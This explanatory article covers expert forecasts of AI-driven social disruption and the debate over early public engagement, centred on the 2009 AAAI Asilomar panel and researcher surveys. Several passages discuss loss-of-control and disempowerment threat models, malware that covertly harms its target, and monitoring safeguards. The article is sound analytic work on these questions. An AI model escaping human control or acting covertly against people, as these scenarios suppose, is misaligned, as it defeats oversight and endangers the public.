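# Expert forecasts of social disruption from advanced AI and the role of public engagement

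## What is being forecast, and what public engagement means

Researchers, economists and technologists have published many forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society. Some expect social disruption, meaning change in work, politics, relationships or security so large and fast that institutions struggle to adapt. Others expect a slower adjustment over decades. Governments, companies and scientific societies have to decide when and how to involve the public in choices about AI before the forecasters agree. If they start early, they can tell people little about what the technology will do, but if they wait, people may have already made up their minds.

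In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the biochemist Paul Berg commented on a private meeting of AI researchers and warned against waiting until "the sides become entrenched like with G.M.O.", referring to genetically modified food. His warning is a claim about cause and effect, so it can be tested against evidence. Testing it takes some preparation, because people who forecast advanced AI often have different events in mind, and people who recommend public engagement often mean different things by it.

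### Capability, use and social effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasters tend to conflate. The first is when some AI system has a capability, quite possibly only inside the company that built it. Next is deployment, when widely used products and workflows include the capability. The third is when its use measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

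People can agree about what AI will be able to do and how widely it will be used, but still disagree about whether it will disrupt society. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both expect that by 2028 an AI system will do everything a bookkeeper does, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes, and that half of small firms will use it by 2032. Ruth thinks the firms will lay off their bookkeepers within a year or two, that the bookkeepers will find no comparable work nearby, and that the towns where many of them live will turn against whichever party is in office. Daniel thinks most firms will keep someone on to deal with the tax office and the bank, and that the other jobs will disappear as bookkeepers retire. Only Ruth is forecasting disruption. Testing the AI system wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about how small firms, local labour markets and voters will respond.

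Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast AI's capabilities, while economists usually forecast the transformation it brings. A prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both come true. The length of such gaps is disputed. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, reached 100 million users in two months. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first measures the delay between adoption and economic effect, and the second measures only the speed of adoption.

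Some social effects can occur before AI is widely used. For example, a single group with an AI system that finds flaws in software could do serious damage before most people had used such a system. Sorting forecasts by level also removes only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

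### HLMI, AGI and the intelligence explosion

Surveys of AI researchers mostly concern HLMI, short for human-level machine intelligence or, in the questionnaires themselves, "high-level machine intelligence". An early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as machines able to match an ordinary person's performance in most professions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, uses a much higher standard, under which unaided machines must "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its questionnaire adds "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the forecasts cover what machines will be able to do but not how they will be used or how they will affect society.

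The same survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation should be close together. But the combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. One possibility they raise is that respondents who think about occupations start to think about adoption, despite the instructions. If so, even experts shift from forecasting capability to forecasting adoption without noticing.

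AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's founding charter uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this across ten mental domains, separately from economic value and physical work. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A system with such a profile might do a great deal of paid work, and so come near the charter's threshold, while falling well short of the paper's.

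Some disagreements about AGI are entirely about definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 argument over whether an early model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The parties largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. The choice of definition also has practical consequences. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

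The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a paragraph that Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later quoted. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

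The argument also needs a premise about how the improvements add up. If each round of redesign yields half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If each round yields more than the last, the total grows until something outside the process stops it. Yudkowsky therefore treats this as an open question about growth rates.

When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers about this idea, they asked whether technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems do nearly all research and development. This version is about the pace of technology, so someone could answer yes and still doubt Good's picture of ever more intelligent machines. Either version, if true, would leave less time to consult the public.

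### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

Public engagement covers any organised exchange between experts or officials and the public about a technology. The term has become very broad. *Public engagement with science* (Weingart, Joubert and Connoway, 2021) cites a British government department that in 2008 applied it to science festivals, museums, cafes, consultations and public dialogue. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) offers a more precise test based on who gives information to whom.

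Rowe and Frewer distinguish three kinds of public engagement by the direction in which information flows. In communication, the sponsor informs the public and seeks no reply, as when a health ministry prints a leaflet about AI in hospitals. In consultation, the public informs the sponsor without dialogue, as when the ministry commissions a poll, and the sponsor treats the answers as opinions people already hold. In participation, the sponsor and the public exchange information, usually in a group, and the discussion may change minds on either side. Rowe and Frewer list more than a hundred named methods, from hotlines to citizens' juries, and derive fourteen classes from them.

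An organiser can exchange information with the public without sharing power. A lay panel, for example, may talk for three days and change nothing. The organiser shares a decision only by giving participants some control over it, such as seats on the committee that decides or a promise to follow their recommendation. Sharing power doesn't require dialogue, since a binding referendum settles the matter without any.

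In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet from the British think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) distinguish three motives for public engagement. The normative motive is that dialogue is part of a healthy democracy, the instrumental motive is that the sponsor wants trust or a smoother launch, and the substantive motive is that the public's contribution makes the decision better. Berg's worry that late debate becomes "very difficult" appears instrumental, though a debate in which people still listen to one another may also produce better decisions.

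### The deficit model

For a long time, scientific bodies engaged the public mainly by informing it. Walter Bodmer's 1985 report for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, made promoting public understanding of science part of every scientist's professional duty. Critics came to call the thinking behind such programmes the deficit model. Price (2021), in *Genetic Food Futures*, uses the sociologist Alan Irwin's definition, in which institutions assume that the public is ignorant about science and would readily accept it if it knew more.

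Weingart and colleagues conclude that the model's prediction that information will bring acceptance "proved wrong". Price draws on research by Brian Wynne, another sociologist, to explain why. Wynne found in 1991 that people's uptake of science depends less on intellectual ability than on trust, social access, and whether anyone negotiates with them instead of imposing authority. When these conditions are good, people absorb and use a remarkable amount. When they ignore information, they have often judged it useless or at odds with their experience.

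This is evidence that information alone is not enough to solve the problem, but knowledge may still make a difference. Deliberative polls are based on the assumption that it does. In these polls, a random sample of people answers questions before and after studying balanced material and discussing it.

Many AI researchers share the deficit model's view that public concern stems from misunderstanding. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". These answers don't show whether the researchers also believe that better information would remove the concerns.

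Experts may themselves lack knowledge about what worries the public. Wilsdon and Willis cite researchers at Lancaster University who compared attitudes to GM crops and to information technology. Policy-makers tended to ask what the risks were, while the public also asked who would take responsibility for surprises and whether those people deserved trust. More facts about the known risks do not answer these additional questions.

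### Upstream engagement and the Collingridge dilemma

Wilsdon and Willis want engagement to move "upstream", when researchers and funders can still change a technology's purposes and design. The public could then discuss who will own the technology, who will benefit, and what it is for. By the time a product is ready for a safety assessment, they argue, political and commercial commitments may have left less room for debate. They fault earlier exercises for relying on expert knowledge, for discussing only risk, and above all for having no way to influence decisions.

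Early, or "upstream", public engagement runs into a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes it in full. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Members of the public face the same problem as regulators. If they discuss AI early, they have to judge effects whose timing experts disagree about by decades. If they discuss it late, they may know what they dislike but be unable to change it.

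Genus and Stirling recover a less cited part of Collingridge's work, in which he treats control as still possible and proposes remedies for decisions under ignorance: keeping several technical options open, preferring choices that someone can later correct, favouring many small units over a few very large ones, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. These remedies change what organisers of an early exercise can sensibly ask. Participants can say which decisions they would want to be able to reverse, even though they cannot know whether AI will disrupt their town.

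Still, AI looks like a hard case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists the issues on which risk management has been most difficult and contentious, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" and risks that depend heavily on how people and politicians respond to an innovation. Both descriptions fit AI, and the second also fits Ruth and Daniel's disagreement.

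Early engagement also has critics. Tait (2010), in *The governance of science*, fears that public engagement will leave decisions about research without solid evidence, so that they shift with public opinion after each new event or media campaign. Tait proposes rules for engagement, with standards for the evidence people bring and for their willingness to listen. The objection is awkward for Berg, because if early opinions move easily, campaigners can move them too, and scientists who open the conversation may prompt people to take sides on a matter they would otherwise have left alone. InSight+ (2016) reported on synthetic biology work by social scientists at the University of Nottingham, who asked whether scientists should speak up before or after the public notices an issue and saw arguments for both.

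### Berg's claim as a hypothesis

The Royal Society, in a 2004 report on nanotechnology that Wilsdon and Willis quote, called for debate "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". Positions are entrenched when people hold them so firmly that new evidence or argument rarely changes their minds, and polarised when the views of different groups are moving further apart.

Opinion can be entrenched without being polarised, as when nine in ten residents of a town, of every age and party, oppose driverless buses and still do after a year of trials that answered every objection they had raised. It can also be polarised but open to change. In another town, the old might have come to oppose the buses and the young to favour them, but a third of each group switches after a weekend of discussion. Two ordinary polls taken some time apart can show polarisation, but showing entrenchment requires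 measuring opinion before and after people encounter new evidence or arguments.

The new evidence also has to be relevant to the person's reason for holding the view. Someone who opposes the buses because drivers will lose their jobs has no reason to change their mind because of a good safety record, and an official who calls that person entrenched is relying on the deficit model. At a US National Academies workshop, Dan Kahan of Yale University described harder cases, in which a dispute over a fact continues despite compelling and widely available evidence that bears directly on it.

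Berg's claim can be tested as a prediction that people will later hold less fixed positions on a technology if organised engagement began early than if it began late or not at all. Whether people later accept or reject the technology is not evidence for or against the claim, because "less fixed" does not mean more favourable. Berg uses "early" to mean before opinions harden, while Wilsdon and Willis use it to mean before funding and institutions are committed to a design. Investors and legislators can lock in a technology while most people have barely thought about it, and engagement at that point would be early in Berg's sense but late in Wilsdon and Willis's.

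The best evidence would come from similar places that met the same technology but began engagement at different times. The hypothesis would gain support if people in the early places later shifted their views more when they heard new arguments, for instance in a deliberative poll. A shift no larger than elsewhere would weaken it. So would finding that engagement begun late, amid open conflict, moved people just as well, because Berg argued that waiting has a downside.

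Real cases are harder to interpret than this. Early engagement may look useless because organisers start early where they expect trouble, or effective because countries whose citizens trust their institutions both start early and argue more calmly. A quiet outcome may mean only that nothing happened to alarm anyone. A panel can also change the minds of all its members without affecting the millions of people outside it, whom Berg was worried about.

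One British case shows why the terms need to be defined in advance. In 1994 the Science Museum and a public research council held a three-day conference in London at which a panel of citizens questioned experts on plant biotechnology. The conference came early, but a bitter national dispute over GM crops still followed. Wilsdon and Willis attribute the failure to the lack of any mechanism for the panel's conclusions to influence the political and public debate. They may well be right, but if supporters of early engagement can dismiss every failure as the wrong kind of engagement, no evidence could count against their hypothesis. The 1994 conference is evidence against the weak form of the hypothesis, that any early exercise is enough. The stronger form, that engagement must be early, reach well beyond the people in the room and have some influence on decisions, can be tested only on cases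 that met all three conditions.

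## The 2009 Asilomar meeting on the future of AI

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in February 2009 wanted to respond to forecasts that had come mostly from outside their field, the best known of them from two technologists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades and thought people would benefit enormously. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found Kurzweil's timetable believable and feared the result might be human extinction.

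### Kurzweil's and Joy's forecasts

Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation provides better tools for building the next. He thinks people expect far too little progress because they extend their recent experience in a straight line. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, for example, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years and a millionfold in thirty. Someone who extended the first ten years in a straight line would expect only about three hundredfold growth after thirty. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass for a human in conversation in 2029, and that the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would have grown enough to transform human life, would come in 2045.

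Kurzweil thought people would share in this growth by merging with the machines. Joy recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described a future in which people gradually replace themselves with robotic technology, download their minds and come close to immortality. Kurzweil allowed for disaster but gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving, and added that people had always accused him of optimism.

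The growth of computing power is the best-supported part of this argument. Many AI researchers doubted the further claim that intelligence would follow once there was enough computing power.

Joy dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Until 1999 he had assumed that computer chips would stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010, when they reached physical limits. Then advances in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that the trend could continue for another thirty years. That would make the machines of 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Joy thought this would be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that a robot that copies itself would then be a small step away.

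Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. One such robot or engineered microbe can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also thought these technologies would be much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and closely guarded information. If knowledge alone were enough, a small group could cause mass destruction, or a laboratory could do so by accident.

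Joy's other fear was that people would drift into dependence on machines. He took it from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski that Kurzweil had reprinted. Kaczynski was the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and whose actions Joy calls criminally insane. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for anyone to run without them. This happens without people choosing to hand over power or machines seizing it. By then, switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski thought that if humans kept control, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work.

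Joy rejected the defences he considered. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could attack the living things it was built to protect. He instead proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, and by the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed. But he admitted that relinquishment would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies, and scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and have the courage to report violations.

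When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is a reasonable reply to a forecast of sudden catastrophe, but it doesn't address the argument that people would become dependent gradually and get used to it.

Some of Joy's forecasts had dates and have failed. He thought the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative by 2010, and it did not. The AI that arrived is software running in data centres, and Joy had regarded runaway replication in computer networks as mostly a nuisance. The argument about dependence holds up better, because it requires neither robots nor replication.

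Joy also wanted people from many backgrounds to discuss these dangers soon. He thought the Pugwash conferences on arms control, which scientists began in 1957, had started roughly fifteen years too late. He noticed that the public was already uneasy about genetically modified food, when more than half the world's soybeans contained genes from other organisms. Nine years later, Berg also used genetically modified food to make a similar point about timing.

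### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. Its president in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz told The New York Times that the society would have had to make some kind of assessment sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He compared some of the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be taken up to heaven.

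The panel's instructions, which AAAI has published, were to consider when AI might succeed at various things, whether the results might disrupt society, and what researchers could do in advance. Members were also to respond to fears that humans would lose control of computers, and to address "the myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety. AAAI lists twenty-five members, nearly all of them AI researchers. They discussed the questions by email and telephone for several months, and nineteen of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

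The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published their findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They explain that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is an excellent place for a reflective meeting, and partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. They thought the comparison was limited because the biologists had suddenly gained a new ability and had paused some of their experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which AI researchers themselves found a little disappointing.

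One of the panel's three subgroups, led by David McAllester, examined the long-term fears and reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and on rules for controlling robots. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman give no reasons for this scepticism beyond their remarks on the pace of progress, and no probabilities or dates. Some recommendations in their report show less confidence. Members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different versions were.

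A subgroup led by Milind Tambe looked at nearer-term problems. It was interested in using AI to protect privacy, and in systems that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to a person. It also considered how criminals and hostile governments might use AI. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such use at the time, but they described a possible example, malware that gathers information about a person or organisation from many sources over a long period, reasons about it, and then secretly does something harmful. They advised researchers to work on defences before there was evidence of such crimes.

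David Waltz's subgroup discussed law and ethics. If an autonomous system gives bad medical advice or picks the wrong target for a weapon, existing law may not make clear who is liable. The subgroup also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. It saw value in involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

### What the newspaper added

John Markoff's article in The New York Times, published in July 2009, a few weeks before the interim report, gives a different impression of the meeting. Markoff described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by recent progress and wrote that they were debating whether to limit some research. Horvitz suggested to him that researchers might do some of this work in a high-security laboratory. Horvitz and Selman's report does not mention limits on research and refers to "the overall comfort of scientists" about radical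 outcomes. The meeting was private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the discussion. Both may be accurate if the scientists were alarmed about crime and weapons but calm about superintelligence.

Job loss is the most important topic that Markoff's account adds to the interim report. According to Markoff, the scientists thought it was legitimate to worry that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and they discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots as possible threats. The interim report does not cover employment, although the panel's instructions had included socioeconomic issues. Markoff also reported that the scientists agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. The interim report mentions weapons only as an example of a high-stakes decision. The scientists also asked what a criminal could do with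 synthetic speech that passed for a human voice.

Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Markoff that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived optimistic about AI and believing that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He left wanting to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of data that organisations collect on people's lives. He did not say that he now agreed with Joy or Kurzweil, so the meeting seems mainly to have changed his view of what scientists should discuss in public.

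Berg, who had organised the 1975 conference, was not on the AI panel, and his remark about genetically modified food was advice to a field outside his own. Markoff's article reports the remark in two sentences, with no supporting evidence.

### Early engagement or reassurance

Berg wanted scientists to engage the public before opposition became unshakable. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, teaching them about AI's promise, and turning their attention to short-term problems that someone could act on.

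Much of this plan fits the deficit model. Horvitz and Selman trace public fear to novels, films and futurists, and their remedy is for scientists to supply information. Rowe and Frewer would call this communication, because information goes only from the panel to the public. The plan also treats the fears as mistakes about probability. Someone worried about who would own the machines, or whether their employer would still need them, would learn little from hearing that a singularity was improbable.

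The deficit model doesn't describe everything the panel did. The panel also published a warning about criminal software that nobody was known to have built, which a group that only wanted to calm people would hardly have done. And there is nothing wrong with correcting a factual mistake. The robot pictured with Markoff's article could open doors and plug itself in to recharge. If a reader believed such machines were about to take over the world, a scientist could usefully have explained how little they could do.

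Horvitz's later writing is mixed in the same way. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) says that scientists should address even unwarranted anxieties, either by showing that the feared outcome is infeasible or by finding ways to make it less likely. The second option allows that worried people might be right. But in the same memo Horvitz also asks how premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable AI research, and which education programmes would inform non-experts. These questions are about protecting research from the public, and they assume that it is the public who has something to learn.

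Berg's advice is vague enough that the panel's plan might satisfy it, and a lecture tour in 2009 would certainly have been early. But Berg complained that in the dispute over modified food people "talk right past each other", and lectures give the audience little chance to be heard. Joy's proposal was closer to real dialogue, since he wanted varied participants and settings where people were not inclined to fear or favour technology for its own sake.

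We can't tell from this episode whose advice was better. AAAI's page on the panel lists the chairs' report, slides from a briefing at a scientific conference and Markoff's article, but no public campaign or consultation, so public opinion in the following years isn't evidence of what either approach would have achieved.

### How the 2009 expectations have fared

Enough has happened since the meeting to check several of the panel's expectations. The best available source for checking them is the November 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University programme that grew out of the 2009 panel. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's main conclusions, and *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes some of its text. In the table below, the expectations about weapons, imitated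 voices and jobs come from Markoff's article, and the others come from the interim report.

| What the panel expected in 2009 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will bring great benefits in healthcare, education, commerce and science. | AI is speeding up scientific research, but its economic benefits do not yet show in macroeconomic data or company returns. |
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely. | None has happened, though AI has advanced faster since 2021 than almost anyone predicted. |
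| A large-scale loss of control is unlikely. | None has happened, but the AI100 panel concludes that risks once seen as pure science fiction are emerging. |
| Criminals and hostile governments may exploit AI. | Cybersecurity has become a major area of risk from the abuse of AI. |
| Robots that kill autonomously exist or soon will. | Military AI is a transformative force in active conflicts, although much of it does not select and kill targets by itself. |
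| Criminals could use synthetic speech that passes for a human voice. | Generated audio, images and video have ended the assumption that recordings are trustworthy evidence. |
| AI will threaten a widening range of jobs. | AI is transforming software development and the creative industries, while the evidence about its effects on work is contested. |
| Progress in AI is gradual and somewhat disappointing. | Progress over the past five years has been unprecedented in its pace. |

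The panel did best on misuse. It warned about crime, weapons and faked voices when the technology was still weak, and all three have become serious problems. But it warned only that these things could happen, without giving dates or probabilities, and people who list enough possible dangers will usually get some right. A stricter test would also count the dangers the panel missed. For example, the interim report does not discuss the possibility that a few companies in two countries would dominate the most advanced AI, which the AI100 panel now counts among its main concerns.

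The panel was right to expect disruption to jobs but seems to have misjudged which ones. The workers affected in its examples were drivers, personal assistants and domestic workers. The AI100 panel describes the creative industries, mathematics and software development as already transformed, and people had believed AI could not do this work.

The two reassuring forecasts are still undecided. An unlikely event can still happen, and because the forecasts give no dates, seventeen years without the events they call unlikely cannot confirm them. Kurzweil's dates have not arrived either. He forecast a machine that passes as human by 2029, and his Singularity is almost two decades away.

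The panel's most important mistake, and its clearest, was about the pace of progress, because the chairs' lack of urgency depended on it. They had contrasted their situation with that of the biologists of 1975 on the grounds that AI was moving slowly, which was no longer true within a few years.

### From the panel to the One Hundred Year Study

The panel apparently never published a final report. In July 2009 Markoff expected one by the end of the year, and in August Horvitz and Selman wrote that it had "not yet been issued". AAAI still lists only the chairs' interim report.

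In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency. Warnings about risk had come from outside the field and struck its members as alarmist. Five years later, according to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main reason is that machines had finally begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman says that Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, was driving around "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to all the methods they already had. The advance came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s,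 but the networks needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to succeed. Selman notes that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had moved away from neural networks.

Selman takes this as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", which holds that progress towards intelligent machines depends mainly on computing power. Joy's forecast had relied on Moravec as well as Kurzweil. The futurists whom the panel doubted had therefore been right about something that many specialists missed, which suggests that the panel's expertise was a weaker guide to the pace of progress than its members supposed. This doesn't make the futurists' other predictions right, and Joy's prediction about assemblers shows how badly an argument from exponential trends can go wrong.

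The plan to reassure the public also had a practical problem. If the panel had run a successful campaign in 2009, many of the researchers behind it would have lost confidence in its message by about 2014. They would then have had to tell people that experts had become less comfortable, and anyone who remembered the original message would have had some reason to distrust the new one. A campaign that explained what researchers were unsure about, and what evidence would change their minds, would have been easier to update.

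The researchers who had become more worried did not agree about what to do. Selman points out that biologists in 1975 could physically contain dangerous experiments and ban a few of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the underlying technologies would be much harder to restrict, such as face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that self-driving cars need. Selman preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a mathematical proof that a system will stay within certain limits, or a separate AI module that monitors it while it runs.

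Horvitz, by contrast, concluded that the panel's questions were too large for a single study. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, which accepted it that June. A standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to assess how AI is developing and how it affects people. Horvitz's founding memo repeats many of the 2009 topics, including liability, criminal use and loss of control, and adds others, such as the use of AI to change people's votes by stealth. It also discusses at length the harm done by adopting useful AI too slowly, especially in medicine. Horvitz expected this harm to keep outweighing the dangers that some people had raised. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the programme also produced the idea for the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field.

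Repeating the exercise shows whether experts' forecasts improve. The panel that reported in 2021 also predicted less than happened. In a talk on the 2026 report, described in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the new panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, set out to explain why insiders had underestimated how far "scaling" (building AI systems with ever more data and computing power) would go. Specialists had thus twice underestimated what more computing power would do, first with neural networks before 2014 and then with the much larger systems behind today's chatbots.

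This record bears on the forecast of the new panel, whose report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. The panel's twelve members expect scaling to give way to other methods. According to Constantin, they think developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much, so the next phase will depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for systems to reason. They may well be right, since a trend can stop even after people have wrongly predicted its end. But the panel warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it, and that if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

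The 2026 panel saw a larger role for the public than the 2009 report did. It concluded that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it. According to Stanford HAI's summary of a later Financial Times article, the panel argued that deploying AI is a collective choice and that society has to be kept in the loop. In 2009, McAllester's subgroup wanted scientists to explain AI to the public but did not suggest that the public should help decide what scientists did with it.

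Constantin reports that in the week before the AI100 report appeared, Americans rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Such votes give people power over a decision, which neither the 2009 panel nor Berg had proposed. But they take place after a company has decided what it wants to build, and they don't show what kind of AI people would have preferred.

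## What AI researchers say when surveyed

The 2009 Asilomar panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but it had about two dozen invited members and gave no probabilities. Since then, several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of researchers about advanced AI. Some of their results seem to conflict, mostly because the teams surveyed different groups and asked different questions. In one large survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, only about 3 per cent of respondents named such a risk as their greatest worry.

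### Four groups, one questionnaire

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) emailed a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek association of published AI researchers, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave a year by which they thought HLMI had an even chance of existing, then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

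| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of HLMI | Average probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The four groups' median dates were within ten years of one another, but the two conference groups thought an extremely bad outcome about three times as likely as the other two did. This may be because the people in the conference groups had chosen to spend several days discussing general AI or its foundations, at conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted, and they knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom call the conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", which suggests another explanation,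 that people who build AI worry less than people who theorise about it. That explanation fits no better, because Müller and Bostrom also say that the vast majority of those at the AGI conferences do technical work.

These two groups were also much more likely to reply. The AGI conference-goers made up a fifth of the people invited but more than two fifths of those who replied. If Müller and Bostrom had weighted each group by the number of people invited, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome would have been about 12 per cent instead of 18. Even that figure wouldn't represent AI researchers in general, because nobody knows how many researchers resemble each group.

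Some people refused to take part because they disagreed with the premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the first conference, told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire "is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had also not responded, so they pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. Only three did, which is far too few to show whether sceptics were under-represented. Two of the three expected HLMI sooner than the rest of their group.

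### The 2023 AI Impacts survey

Grace and colleagues, working with the research group AI Impacts, surveyed a much broader sample of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. This removed the reliance on conferences about AGI, but the results were still very sensitive to question wording.

The best-known example is the gap of almost seventy years between the even-chance dates for HLMI and for the full automation of labour. The 2022 survey had an even wider gap, with dates of 2060 and 2164, so the result isn't limited to one sample. The gap is much smaller for early dates. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The wording therefore makes the most difference to forecasts of how long the slow scenarios might take.

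The extinction question shows a similar problem. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others about the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10 per cent chance.

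The 5 per cent covers both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. A respondent could therefore answer 30 per cent while thinking extinction very unlikely.

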